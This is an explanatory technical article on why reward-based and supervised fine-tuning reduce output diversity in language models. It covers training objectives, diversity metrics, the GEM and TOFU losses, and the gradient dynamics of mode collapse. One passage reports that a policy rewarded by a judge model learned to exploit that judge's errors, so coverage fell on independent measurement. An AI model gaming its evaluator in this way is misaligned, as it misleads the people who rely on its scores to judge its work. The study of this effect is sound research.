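# Mode coverage and sample diversity: fine-tuning for maximum reward compared with sampling in proportion to reward

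## What fine-tuning optimises and how coverage is measured

A generative model produces text, images, molecules or other objects by drawing them at random from a probability distribution. Developers usually train it on a large body of data, then fine-tune it, either on example answers or with a reward, a number that scores each output. Fine-tuning with a reward tends to raise quality and reduce variety. For example, a language model that could solve a problem in three ways before fine-tuning may use one of them nearly every time afterwards. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for this pattern.

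A mode is a distinct output, or a cluster of similar outputs, with high reward. Mode coverage is the share of modes that the model gives enough probability for sampling to find them. Mode collapse occurs when the model concentrates probability on a few modes even though others have comparable reward. Most fine-tuning with rewards aims to maximise the average reward. Other methods, of which generative flow networks (GFlowNets) are the best known, instead train a model to produce each output with probability proportional to its reward.

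### Outputs and their probabilities

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Given the prompt x and the text so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token and draws one. The probability of a whole output y is the product of these step-by-step probabilities:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

π stands for "policy", which in reinforcement learning (learning from reward) means a rule for choosing actions. Here the policy is the model being fine-tuned. The reference model, π₀, is a frozen copy of the model as it was before fine-tuning.

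A trajectory is one sequence of steps, and an outcome is the final answer or object it leads to. Many trajectories can lead to the same outcome, as when a thousand derivations all end in the number 12. An outcome's probability is the sum of the probabilities of all its trajectories, so an outcome with many trajectories starts with an advantage. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) uses a small grid in which 35 paths lead to one goal and 7 lead to another with the same reward. If every path were equally likely, the first goal would be reached five times as often as the second.

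For example, a prompt might have four possible answers, A, B, C and D, with probabilities 0.60, 0.06, 0.04 and 0.30 under the reference model. A, B and C are correct and earn a reward of 1, while D is wrong and earns 0. The three correct answers are the modes, and the reference model gives A far more probability than B or C.

### Three training objectives

Supervised fine-tuning uses example answers and no reward. Training lowers the average negative log-probability of the examples:

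L(π) = − average over examples (x, y) of log π(y | x)

If nine examples in ten gave answer A and one gave B, the loss would be lowest for a policy with exactly those proportions.

Reward maximisation lets the model produce its own answers and scores them. The quantity to raise is the expected return, the average reward of outputs drawn from the policy:

J(π) = Σ π(y | x) r(x, y), summed over all outputs y

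The reward r may come from a second model trained on human preferences or from an automatic check, such as a comparison with a known solution or a set of unit tests. A reward based on an automatic check is called verifiable, and is usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The usual set-up treats a complete answer as a single action with a single score, whereas in classical reinforcement learning an agent collects rewards over many steps (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

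The third objective subtracts a penalty for leaving the reference model:

J(π) − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the gap between two distributions, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The smaller β is, the further the policy can move from its starting point to increase reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on a mathematical language model, used a β of 0.04, and GX-Chen and colleagues describe 0.001 as common. Lambert notes that many developers of reasoning models switch the penalty off.

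The divergence has two directions. Write p for a target distribution, the one the policy would have if training optimised its objective perfectly. Then

forward KL: KL(p ‖ π) = Σ p(y) log (p(y) / π(y))

reverse KL: KL(π ‖ p) = Σ π(y) log (π(y) / p(y))

Forward KL averages over samples from the target, and reverse KL averages over samples from the policy. Suppose the target gives A, B and C a probability of one third each, and the policy always answers A. Reverse KL is log 3, about 1.1, which is finite because the target gives A nonzero probability. Forward KL is infinite because the policy gives B and C zero probability. If the policy is instead the reference model, forward KL is about 1.08, and reverse KL is infinite because the policy sometimes answers D, which has zero probability under the target.

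Lambert shows that the supervised loss equals forward KL from the distribution behind the examples, up to a constant. Maximising reward under the KL penalty is equivalent to minimising reverse KL to a target proportional to π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β). These unnormalised weights become probabilities when divided by their sum over all outputs, called the partition function and written Z. The sum is trivial for four answers, but nobody can compute it directly for all possible texts of a few hundred tokens, and many of the field's methods exist to work around this problem.

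### PPO and GRPO

Most reward maximisation in the literature on language models uses one of two algorithms. Both sample outputs from the current policy, then raise the probability of outputs that scored better than expected and lower the probability of the rest. The difference between an output's score and the expected score is called the advantage.

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced proximal policy optimisation (PPO) in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. PPO takes the expected value from a second network, the value function, which is trained alongside the policy. It also limits each update by clipping the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one, typically to between 0.8 and 1.2. Once the ratio rises above this range for an action with a positive advantage, or falls below it for one with a negative advantage, the objective stays constant and its gradient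 is zero. On seven simulated robotics tasks, the average normalised score was 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 with neither clipping nor a penalty.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), from *DeepSeekMath*, drops the value function. For each prompt it draws a group of answers, 64 in the original experiments, and computes each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward and dividing by its standard deviation. The KL penalty enters the loss as a separate term. If seven of ten samples from the four-answer model are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of about 0.65, whether it is a common A or a rare C, and each wrong answer has about −1.53. If all ten are correct, or none are, every advantage is zero, and *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) points out that the group then contributes no gradient except through the KL term.

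### Why expected return is silent about coverage

Expected return is linear in the probabilities, so moving an amount δ of probability from A to B changes it by δ × (r(B) − r(A)), whatever the two probabilities were. In the example, A and B have equal rewards, so the change is zero. The expected return is π(A) + π(B) + π(C), and any policy that never answers D scores the maximum of 1. Expected return therefore can't be used to distinguish a policy that always answers A from one that splits evenly among A, B and C. If B earned 1.01 instead of 1, the unique best policy would always answer B.

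Such ties are normal with verifiable rewards, since every correct answer earns the same reward. Many policies then maximise the objective, and which one training reaches depends on the starting point and the algorithm. A policy that starts with an even split between correct answers loses no reward by keeping it, so the tie alone does not push training toward collapse. The KL penalty breaks the tie in favour of the reference model's own proportions.

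An early experiment in *Amortizing Intractable Inference in Large Language Models* isolates the difference between maximising a reward and matching a distribution. Hu, Jain and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, for a random integer drawn uniformly between 0 and 100, and its answers were far from uniform. PPO with an equal reward for every valid integer taught the model to give valid numbers but did not correct the skew, as expected, because equal rewards give an expected gradient of zero among valid answers. GFlowNet fine-tuning brought the original model's answers very close to uniform, with a KL divergence from the uniform distribution of 9.75 × 10⁻⁵, compared with 3.37 before fine-tuning. The paper acknowledges that supervised fine-tuning could have done this too, since uniform integers are easy to generate as training data. The experiment provides little evidence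 about harder tasks.

### Measuring coverage

Expected return does not measure coverage, so researchers need other measures, and these give conflicting results even when there are only four possible answers. The table applies five of them to the reference model and three other policies. Recovery rate is the fraction of all correct answers that appear among the samples, and the table shows its expected value for ten samples. Pass@10 is the chance that at least one of ten samples is correct. The ℓ1 distance is the sum of the absolute differences between the policy's probabilities and an even split among A, B and C.

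| Policy | Expected return | Outcome entropy | Pass@10 | Recovery rate | ℓ1 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.70 | 0.97 | above 0.999 | 60% | 1.13 |
| Always A | 1.00 | 0 | 1 | 33% | 1.33 |
| Even among A, B, C | 1.00 | 1.10 | 1 | 98% | 0 |
| Even among all four | 0.75 | 1.39 | above 0.999 | 94% | 0.50 |

Entropy, −Σ p log p, measures how spread out a policy's answers are, and its exponential can be read as an effective number of answers. Entropy does not depend on reward, so wrong answers can raise it. The reference model has the highest value in the table, 2.6 effective answers, but it gives the wrong answer, D, a quarter of the time. Leaving out D and rescaling the other probabilities reduces the effective number to 1.7.

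A more common error is to compute entropy over tokens or whole texts instead of outcomes. Entropy then rises with variation in wording, even when the answer stays the same. A policy that expressed answer A in a thousand equally likely ways would have an entropy of 6.9 over texts but zero over outcomes. Other lexical measures have the same problem, along with others of their own. For example, distinct-n, the share of n-word sequences in a text that are unique, is sensitive to text length, so *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) also reports a length-corrected version.

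An embedding model turns each text into a vector meant to reflect its meaning, and the usual diversity score is the mean distance between all pairs of vectors. In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) compared 21 embedding-based scores on simulated points and on Wikipedia text. They separately varied the number of categories, how evenly items were spread among them, and how far apart the categories were. Several alternatives beat mean pairwise distance on all three, and a score computed from a graph over the embeddings did best overall. Mean pairwise distance is weak partly because it barely rises as categories are added once there are already many. If categories are at distance 1 from each other and items within a category coincide, ten equal categories give a mean distance of 0.90 and fifty give 0.98. Diversity can also be measured by the exponential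 of the entropy of the normalised similarity matrix, which *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) interprets as an effective number of modes.

Another measure of coverage is the number of distinct outcomes. For open-ended prompts, counting them requires a classifier that groups outputs by whether they are functionally equivalent. *Beyond Surface Alignment* reports the number of groups as the distinct score, while *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) divides that number by the number of samples. Neither version measures quality, so a new wrong answer raises the score as much as a new right one.

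Recovery rate solves this problem when someone can list every correct answer. Sinha and colleagues used it on puzzles with finite solution sets, such as finding all causal graphs consistent with a set of interventions. They also plotted the number of distinct solutions against the number of samples, which is useful because recovery depends heavily on sample count. The reference model in the example recovers 60% of the correct answers on average with ten samples and 99% with a hundred. Because a single appearance counts as recovery, the rate can be high even if the model produces some answers far more often than others.

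Pass@k is the measure most papers on reasoning report. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, supplied the standard estimator. One draws n samples for a problem, with n at least k, counts the c correct ones, and computes

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the chance that a random choice of k samples contains no correct one. Plugging the observed success rate c/n into 1 − (1 − c/n)ᵏ looks simpler but gives values that are too low on average. With three correct samples in ten and k = 5, the unbiased estimate is 0.92 and the simple one 0.83.

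Variety helps pass@k indirectly. For one of their models, Chen and colleagues found that the best sampling temperature, which controls how random the draws are, was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for a hundred. But pass@k measures only whether any sample is correct. In the table, the policy that always answers A gets a perfect score, as does the even split. A fall in pass@k at large k shows that a model can no longer find some solutions, but a high value does not show that it finds more than one.

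When the target distribution is known, one can measure how far the sampler's distribution is from it. Hu and colleagues did this with KL divergence for random integers, and Sinha and colleagues used ℓ1 distance on a grid. This is the most complete test of a sampler because it accounts for missing modes, imbalance and wrong answers together. However, it is mostly limited to problems small enough to enumerate, and one cannot tell from a single number which of the three faults is responsible.

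Most mathematics problems have one correct final answer, so the diversity of interest is in the method. In *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared word-overlap and embedding distances with annotators' labels of whether two correct solutions used the same approach. By these measures, small changes of notation could put two solutions with the same approach further apart than two with different approaches. The team therefore used a language model, GPT-5.2, to sort correct solutions by approach. Its labels matched the human labels on 85% of 80 pairs, while the annotators agreed with each other on 80%.

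Coverage measured this way can move in the opposite direction to pass@k. After GRPO training of a three-billion-parameter model, pass@32 on olympiad problems rose from 60.3% to 64.4%, while the average number of approaches among 16 correct solutions fell from 2.30 to 1.79. The two measurements come from different problem sets, so they do not show the trade-off on individual problems. A seven-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern.

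A judge model can make systematic errors, and a policy trained on its judgments will learn to exploit them. Lee and colleagues rewarded a policy for approaches that a second judge, built on a Qwen model, classified as distinct. Coverage fell by 18% when measured with that judge and by 38% when measured with GPT-5.2, which was not used in training. All three versions of the reward left the model with fewer approaches than plain GRPO.

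## Why imitating example answers narrows a model

Models usually become less varied after supervised fine-tuning, even though its objective should favour coverage. It minimises forward KL, which is infinite if the policy gives zero probability to anything in the data.

Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, checked this on six models of 8 to 14 billion parameters. They trained each model for one pass through Alpaca, a set of about 52,000 instructions with answers. They then sampled ten responses to each prompt in two sets, one of unfinished short stories and one of everyday questions. They measured self-BLEU, the overlap in words and phrases among responses to the same prompt, on a scale from 0 to 100. For Mistral-12B, overlap rose from 11.4 to 22.5 on the stories and from 12.7 to 44.5 on the questions. It rose in 11 of the 12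 combinations of model and prompt set. The exception was Qwen-3-8B on the stories, where overlap was already high because of earlier post-training. When they trained on a second dataset, UltraFeedback, overlap rose in all 12 combinations.

A judge model also rated most of the fine-tuned models' responses higher, so some of the variety that disappeared was probably poor text. Self-BLEU measures only the overlap between responses, so a higher score could reflect the loss of good responses or poor ones.

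### One demonstration per prompt

Forward KL penalizes a policy for dropping an answer only if that answer is in the data, and most fine-tuning sets contain one answer per prompt. In the earlier example, the reference model gives answers A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.60, 0.06, 0.04 and 0.30. If the only demonstration is B, the target gives B a probability of 1, and forward KL reduces to −log π(B). A and C are also correct, but they have zero probability under this target, so the loss does not penalize dropping them and is lowest when the policy always answers B.

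The model becomes more varied before it narrows to that point. Suppose it has one adjustable score, or logit, for each answer, and turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating and normalising them. A gradient step raises B's logit in proportion to 1 − π(B) and lowers every other logit in proportion to that answer's own probability. With a learning rate of 1, the first step changes the four logits by −0.60, +0.94, −0.04 and −0.30. The new probabilities are 0.44, 0.21, 0.05 and 0.30, which raises the effective number of answers from 2.6 to 3.3. After five steps, B's probability has reached 0.81 and the effective number has fallen to 2.0. Further training moves the effective number toward 1.

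Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, object to both features of this process. Training lowers the probability of every alternative, however sensible, so an example that reads "I like coffee" makes "tea" less likely. Training also has no natural stopping point, because the loss keeps falling until the alternatives have no probability left.

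Real models share parameters across prompts, which weakens this conclusion. If similar prompts have demonstrations in different styles, and the network can't predict which style goes with which prompt, it reaches its lowest possible loss by learning a mixture of styles. Pretraining benefits from this because the model can't memorise every continuation in so much text. Fine-tuning sets are much smaller, and Li and colleagues argue that the supervised loss, usually called cross-entropy, suits pretraining better than fine-tuning.

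### Memorisation and the fall in pass@k

Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, fine-tuned two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-2.5-0.5B, for ten epochs on 30,000 worked solutions to mathematics problems. Pass@1 kept rising, while pass@4 and pass@32 peaked much earlier. To see why, they drew 100 solutions from Gemma for each problem in GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. As training continued, the model converged on a single derivation for each problem, and its solutions became more alike in their final answers, sequences of arithmetic operations and embeddings.

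A simple linear classifier behaves similarly. When it can separate its training examples perfectly, gradient descent keeps enlarging its weights, because larger weights always lower the loss a little more, and its predicted probabilities approach 0 or 1. Dang and colleagues suggest that language models become overconfident in a similar way when they overfit their demonstrations. These models are then overconfident on new problems too, including those they get wrong.

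This explains how pass@1 and pass@k can move in opposite directions. Write ρ for the chance that one sample solves a given problem. Average pass@k depends on how ρ varies between problems as well as on its mean:

average pass@k ≤ 1 − [(mean of 1 − ρ)² + variance of ρ]^(k/2)

Suppose an early checkpoint solves every problem half the time. Its pass@1 is 0.50 and its pass@4 is 0.94. A later checkpoint solves 60% of the problems 98% of the time and the others 2% of the time. Its pass@1 is higher, at 0.60, but its pass@4 is only 0.63, because repeated attempts at a problem mostly give the same answer.

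The paper's remedy is to average the weights of a late checkpoint with those from the end of the first epoch, a variant of a technique called WiSE-FT. Pass@1 and pass@k then both rose throughout training. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, the averaged Gemma did 5–7% better than the final checkpoint when a vote or a reward model chose among its samples. Sampling the final checkpoint at temperature 1.5 also made the solutions more varied but lowered average accuracy.

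The effect was weaker in a more realistic setting. When Dang and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model for five epochs on 114,000 varied reasoning examples, pass@16 and pass@32 on a harder competition never fell, though their growth slowed early. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) disputes the wider claim, reporting that pass@5 and pass@10 mostly rose together with pass@1 in models trained by reinforcement learning. These results concern a different training stage and smaller values of k, so they do not refute the supervised result, but they are evidence against a general rule that fine-tuning lowers pass@k.

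### Rare patterns and forgotten knowledge

Even without memorisation, forward KL does little to preserve rare patterns. If 1% of the examples follow some unusual pattern and the policy produces it a tenth as often, 0.1% of the time, forward KL is only 0.014. The penalty is infinite if the policy never produces the pattern but very small if it occasionally does, and a short training run may end before removing that small penalty. Klypa and Cherednichenko name this neglect of rare patterns as one of two causes of narrowing.

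The other cause is forgetting. A pretrained model can produce many continuations that the fine-tuning set doesn't contain, and training on the set lowers their probability or overwrites the weights that support them. Li and colleagues found that average performance on six standard benchmarks dropped by 1.5 points after fine-tuning with cross-entropy, and by 0.3 points with a loss designed to preserve diversity. Klypa and Cherednichenko trained small adapter modules for one epoch and saw little difference between such losses and cross-entropy on two knowledge tests. The link between forgotten facts and lost variety is therefore plausible but not firmly established.

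### Training on a model's own successes

Some fine-tuning data comes from the model itself. In STaR (self-taught reasoner), the model attempts each problem and is then trained on the attempts that end in the right answer. RAFT (reward-ranked fine-tuning) trains the model on the samples that a reward model scores highest. Both methods repeat this sampling and training.

Filtering for correctness does not by itself narrow the choice among correct answers. In the running example, it would remove D and give A, B and C probabilities of 0.857, 0.086 and 0.057, which preserves their ratios. Further rounds would change nothing if samples were unlimited, but with finite samples each round copies the random sampling errors of the one before. Suppose each round keeps ten correct answers and training reproduces their proportions exactly. The chance that two random answers differ then shrinks by a tenth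 per round on average, from 0.25 at the start to 0.09 after ten rounds. An answer missing from one round's sample cannot reappear later. If each round keeps only one answer per prompt, the first round removes all variety.

Parameter sharing slows this drift in real models, and choosing only top-scoring answers speeds it up. For direct evidence of the drift, Dang and colleagues rely on other work. They cite earlier work that observed diversity collapse in self-improvement, and a theoretical account that calls it sharpening.

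### GEM

The diversity-preserving loss of Li and colleagues is called GEM, for game-theoretic entropy maximisation. It changes how hard training pushes down each alternative. For every token it computes a sharpened copy of the policy, with a temperature τ between 0 and 1:

q(y) ∝ π(y)^(1/τ)

The loss for a demonstrated token y* is then

L = Σ q(y) log π(y) − log π(y*)

and training treats q as a constant when it computes the gradient. Each alternative's logit falls in proportion to q(y) instead of π(y). In the running example with τ = 0.7, the first step lowers C's logit by 0.015 instead of 0.04, while A, the current favourite, loses 0.70 instead of 0.60. When B has reached 0.81, the upward push on it is 0.08 instead of 0.19, so training slows down earlier.

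If the data follow a distribution p, the best policy under GEM is proportional to p^τ. This policy also minimises reverse KL to p minus an entropy bonus of weight 1/τ − 1. With τ ≈ 0.7, if the data were split 90:10 between two answers, the policy would split its probability about 82:18. The entropy bonus causes this shift, not the direction of the divergence, because without the bonus the best policy is p, as it is for cross-entropy. With a single demonstration, p^τ is still a single point, so GEM delays the collapse without removing its cause.

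The main test used Llama-3.1-8B, trained for three epochs on 61,000 examples from UltraFeedback. The average entropy of the next-token distribution was 0.76 with GEM and 0.42 with cross-entropy. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, pass@100 was 82.5% with GEM and 75.5% with cross-entropy, while single-attempt accuracy was nearly identical (32.6% and 32.7%). For chat, a reward model picked the best of 32 responses, which was then compared with a response from GPT-4. The win rate was 50.4% with GEM and 47.3% with cross-entropy. Li and colleagues also report gains over cross-entropy in four other models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters.

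Direct measurements showed only small differences in diversity. Mean embedding distance, scaled to 100, was 14.2 for the pretrained model, 13.9 after fine-tuning with cross-entropy and 15.4 after fine-tuning with GEM. The pretrained model had five worked examples in its prompt, which may have narrowed its output.

Klypa and Cherednichenko later proved that GEM has exactly the same gradient as cross-entropy computed at temperature τ and multiplied by τ. A fully trained GEM model with τ = 0.7 would therefore match a cross-entropy model sampled at a temperature of 1/0.7, or about 1.4. Li and colleagues sampled both models at 0.6, which for GEM corresponds to a cross-entropy temperature of about 0.86. Chen and colleagues had already shown that higher temperatures work better with many attempts, so this difference may explain some of the gain in pass@100. It probably doesn't explain all of it,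 because fine-tuning stops well short of the optimum and GEM's single-attempt accuracy did not fall.

### TOFU

Klypa and Cherednichenko combine GEM with focal loss, a method from computer vision that gives more weight to examples the model predicts badly. Their tempered focal loss (TOFU) is

L = −g(π(y*)) × τ log q(y*)

g(p) = (1 − p)^γ − γ p (1 − p)^(γ−1) log p

where q is again the sharpened policy and training treats g as a constant. With γ = 3, the setting they chose, g is 1.29 for a token with probability 0.1, 0.38 at 0.5 and 0.004 at 0.9. Tokens that the model already predicts confidently hardly affect the weights any more.

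The table gives results on the everyday questions for the three models that had only been pretrained. Each cell shows self-BLEU, where lower means more varied, followed by the judge's quality score out of 5 in brackets.

| Fine-tuning loss | Mistral-12B | OLMo-2-13B | Pythia-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (pretrained) | 12.7 (3.8) | 13.9 (3.8) | 8.4 (2.6) |
| Cross-entropy | 44.5 (4.2) | 45.0 (4.3) | 35.9 (3.8) |
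| Focal loss | 29.3 (4.1) | 29.0 (4.2) | 22.2 (3.6) |
| GEM | 27.7 (4.1) | 27.0 (4.1) | 17.6 (3.5) |
| TOFU | 21.2 (4.0) | 21.3 (4.1) | 16.1 (3.5) |

TOFU recovers much of the lost variety for a small drop in quality, but it beats GEM mostly on variety of wording. On NoveltyBench, which counts how many of ten responses differ in meaning, Mistral-12B scored 6.6 after training with cross-entropy, 8.0 with GEM and 8.2 with TOFU. Across all six models trained on Alpaca, TOFU scored only 0.1 to 0.3 higher than GEM.

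The team also trained three mathematics models and drew 16 solutions per problem. On MinervaMath, a set of science-related problems, Qwen-2.5-Math-7B found at least one correct solution for 30.9% of problems after training with cross-entropy, 34.9% with GEM and 38.6% with TOFU. The cross-entropy models ran at a temperature of 1.0 and the others at 0.3, so temperature may explain part of the difference between cross-entropy and the other two methods. At the same temperature, TOFU solved more problems than GEM in all nine combinations of model and benchmark, but had a lower average success rate in all nine.

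Klypa and Cherednichenko take the success of GEM as evidence that forgetting reduces diversity, and the success of focal loss as evidence that neglect of rare patterns does too. Neither inference is strong, because GEM raises entropy whatever caused the loss of diversity, and focal loss also stops training on tokens the model has already learned, which would help just as much if memorisation were the cause.

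### Which stage narrows a model most

Early work attributed most of the loss of diversity to learning from preferences. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) compared a supervised 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model with the same model after PPO training against a reward model trained on human preferences. Both models wrote 16 summaries of each of 500 Reddit posts. The PPO model's summaries of a given post were much less varied in their word sequences and embeddings. A third measure, which counts contradictions and entailments between outputs, showed no meaningful difference, and neither did initial tests on instruction following. Strengthening the KL penalty, which should have kept the PPO model closer to the more varied supervised model, reduced diversity further. Because the comparison starts from the supervised model,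 it can't show how much variety supervised training had already removed.

O'Mahony, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2024), in *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, measured diversity at each step of the pipeline and found that supervised and reward-based training affect token-level and output-level diversity differently. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) give the most detailed breakdown. They used the seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models, whose developers published a checkpoint after every stage. The Think and Instruct versions went through supervised fine-tuning, then direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The RL-Zero versions went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. The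 table shows the change in mean embedding distance between 16 outputs, as a percentage of the pretrained model's value, averaged over 15 tasks.

| Version | Supervised | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

By this measure, supervised fine-tuning removed the most diversity in both versions that used it. But the order of the stages matters, since DPO had little diversity left to remove from Think. The training data also matter. Think learned from 2.3 million reasoning traces written by only two other models. Instruct's supervised stage started from the narrowed Think checkpoint, used answers from a wider set of sources, and recovered a median of 40% of the lost diversity. More imitation can therefore widen a model if the examples are varied enough, though retraining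 a collapsed model may have its own effects.

The ranking also depends on the task. On GSM8K, Instruct lost 37% of the pretrained model's diversity during reinforcement learning, the largest loss in any stage other than supervised training.

Lexical diversity, measured as the number of distinct word sequences adjusted for length, instead stayed level or rose during post-training. In story writing, it rose from 0.23 to 0.80 for Think while embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. This seems to conflict with the rise in self-BLEU that Klypa and Cherednichenko found, but the two measures capture different things. Counts of distinct sequences also drop when a text repeats itself, which pretrained models often do at low temperatures, and Karouzos and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.6.

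Part of the loss in embedding distance comes from the removal of wrong answers. Karouzos and colleagues recomputed diversity among only the correct outputs on six tasks with automatic checks. On a test of following precise instructions, 83% of the decline remained, but on a set of basic programming problems only 38% did. Think kept more variety among correct answers than Instruct, even though its supervised stage had reduced overall diversity more steeply.

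## The case that reward maximisation itself causes collapse

Every policy that gives only correct answers has the same expected return, so expected return alone cannot explain why training ends at a narrow one. Sinha and colleagues (ICML 2026) argue that the cause is how training increases expected return. Expected return weights each outcome's reward by the policy's probability of producing it, so a common outcome gets a larger update than an equally good rare one and becomes even more common. On this account, collapse would occur even with perfect exploration and exact gradients. Entropy bonuses and KL penalties would slow it without removing the cause.

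### The feedback loop

Suppose the policy has one logit z for each outcome, so that pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σ exp(zₖ). Raising zᵢ increases pᵢ at rate pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) and lowers every other pₖ at rate pₖpᵢ. The gradient of expected return is therefore

∂J/∂zᵢ = pᵢ(rᵢ − r̄) = pᵢaᵢ

where r̄ is the policy's average reward and aᵢ is the advantage. The log-ratio of two probabilities is the difference of their logits, so under gradient ascent in very small steps it changes at the rate

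d/dt log(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

If the two outcomes have the same positive advantage, the likelier one gains on the other.

In the four-answer example, the average reward is 0.70, so A, B and C each have an advantage of 0.30 and the wrong answer D has an advantage of −0.70. The logits change at rates of 0.18, 0.018, 0.012 and −0.21. A's logit rises ten times as fast as B's only because A is ten times as likely. B's logit rises too slowly to stop its probability from falling from the first step, even though B is correct.

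The table follows exact gradient ascent from this starting point. Training time is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate.

| Training time | Accuracy | A | B | C | Ratio of A to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 0.600 | 0.060 | 0.040 | 10 |
| 5 | 90% | 0.826 | 0.045 | 0.029 | 19 |
| 55 | 99% | 0.963 | 0.016 | 0.011 | 59 |
| 510 | 99.9% | 0.990 | 0.005 | 0.003 | 185 |

Algorithms that differ only in how they scale the gradient follow the same path at different speeds. d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, prove this for Dr. GRPO, which omits GRPO's division by the standard deviation, and MaxRL, which divides by the group's mean reward instead. It also holds for GRPO without clipping or a KL term, because the advantages depend only on which samples were correct. The first column of the table would change,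 but the ratio at each level of accuracy would not.

### How far the theorem reaches

If every outcome earns the same reward, all advantages are zero and exact gradients do not change the policy. The feedback loop therefore requires some outcomes with below-average reward. The loop runs in reverse for those outcomes, so the more common of two equally bad answers loses probability faster.

When only the correct answers tie, the advantage that drives their probabilities apart is one minus the accuracy, so it shrinks as accuracy rises. In the table, the log-ratio of A to B grows at a rate of 0.16 at the start, 0.08 at 90% accuracy and under 0.01 at 99%. Sinha and colleagues describe the ratio's growth as exponential, which would require the log-ratio to grow at a constant rate.

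A proof in Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, makes it possible to work out the true growth. The paper studies models that mix several fixed behaviours, and its mathematics is the same with behaviours in place of answers. The trick is to follow exp(−z) instead of z. This quantity changes at a rate of −aᵢ / Σ exp(zₖ), which is the same for all outcomes with equal reward, so the difference between any two of them never changes. If the logits start at the log-probabilities, exp(−z) is 1.67 for A and 16.67 for B, and the difference stays at 15. The ratio of A to B is then

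p_A / p_B = 1 + 15 / exp(−z_A)

As training drives exp(−z_A) toward zero, the ratio grows without limit. With one wrong answer, the ratio eventually grows as the square root of training time, so ten times as much training multiplies it by about 3.2. With n wrong answers, the exponent is n/(n + 1), which is below 1. GRPO's division by the standard deviation speeds up the growth, but it is still a power of training time.

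Barzdukas and colleagues leave open whether the tied outcomes settle at fixed shares of the probability or the leader ends up with all of it. d'Aliberti and colleagues state that the leader ends up with all of it, and a short argument confirms this. The four logit changes always sum to zero and D's logit falls without limit, so at least one correct answer's logit must rise without limit. The constant differences allow only the leader's logit to do so. The collapse that Sinha and colleagues predict therefore does occur in this model, but slowly, and mostly after the policy has become accurate.

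The claim that an early leader can't be overtaken is wrong for exact gradients when rewards differ. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that every outcome with less than the best reward eventually loses all its probability, however likely it was at the start. If A had a large head start and earned 1 while B earned 1.01, B would eventually overtake A, but only after more than 50,000 units of training time, while accuracy reaches 99% after about 55. No practical run would last that long, so a slightly higher reward gives little protection against a large head start.

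The choice of update rule matters more. Natural gradient ascent measures the size of a step by how much it changes the distribution, not the logits, and this cancels the factor pᵢ. Each logit then rises at a rate equal to its reward, and the log-ratio changes at the rate rᵢ − rⱼ, so answers with equal rewards keep their proportions exactly. In the example, accuracy reaches 99% after 3.7 units of training time, with A at 0.85, B at 0.08 and C at 0.06, and A is still about ten times as likely as B. The objective is the same as before, so maximising expected return does not by itself make collapse inevitable.

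Sinha and colleagues write in their abstract that the log-ratio evolves linearly in the reward difference, whatever the optimisation algorithm. That describes the natural gradient, under which ties are stable, but it doesn't match the formula in their theorem. Developers train language models with ordinary gradients, usually rescaled by an optimiser, on parameters that many answers share, so neither idealised case fits exactly, though the ordinary gradient is probably closer.

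The theorem also covers only pure expected return, although Sinha and colleagues say that it holds with entropy bonuses and KL penalties. An entropy bonus of weight τ adds τ(−log pᵢ − H) to each advantage, where H is the policy's entropy. This term is positive for rare answers and negative for common ones, and it does not vanish as accuracy rises. The best policy under the bonus has probabilities proportional to exp(r/τ), so answers with equal reward are equally likely. Under a KL penalty, the best policy instead keeps the reference model's proportions among tied answers. Both terms therefore change which policy training converges to, as well as how fast it converges.

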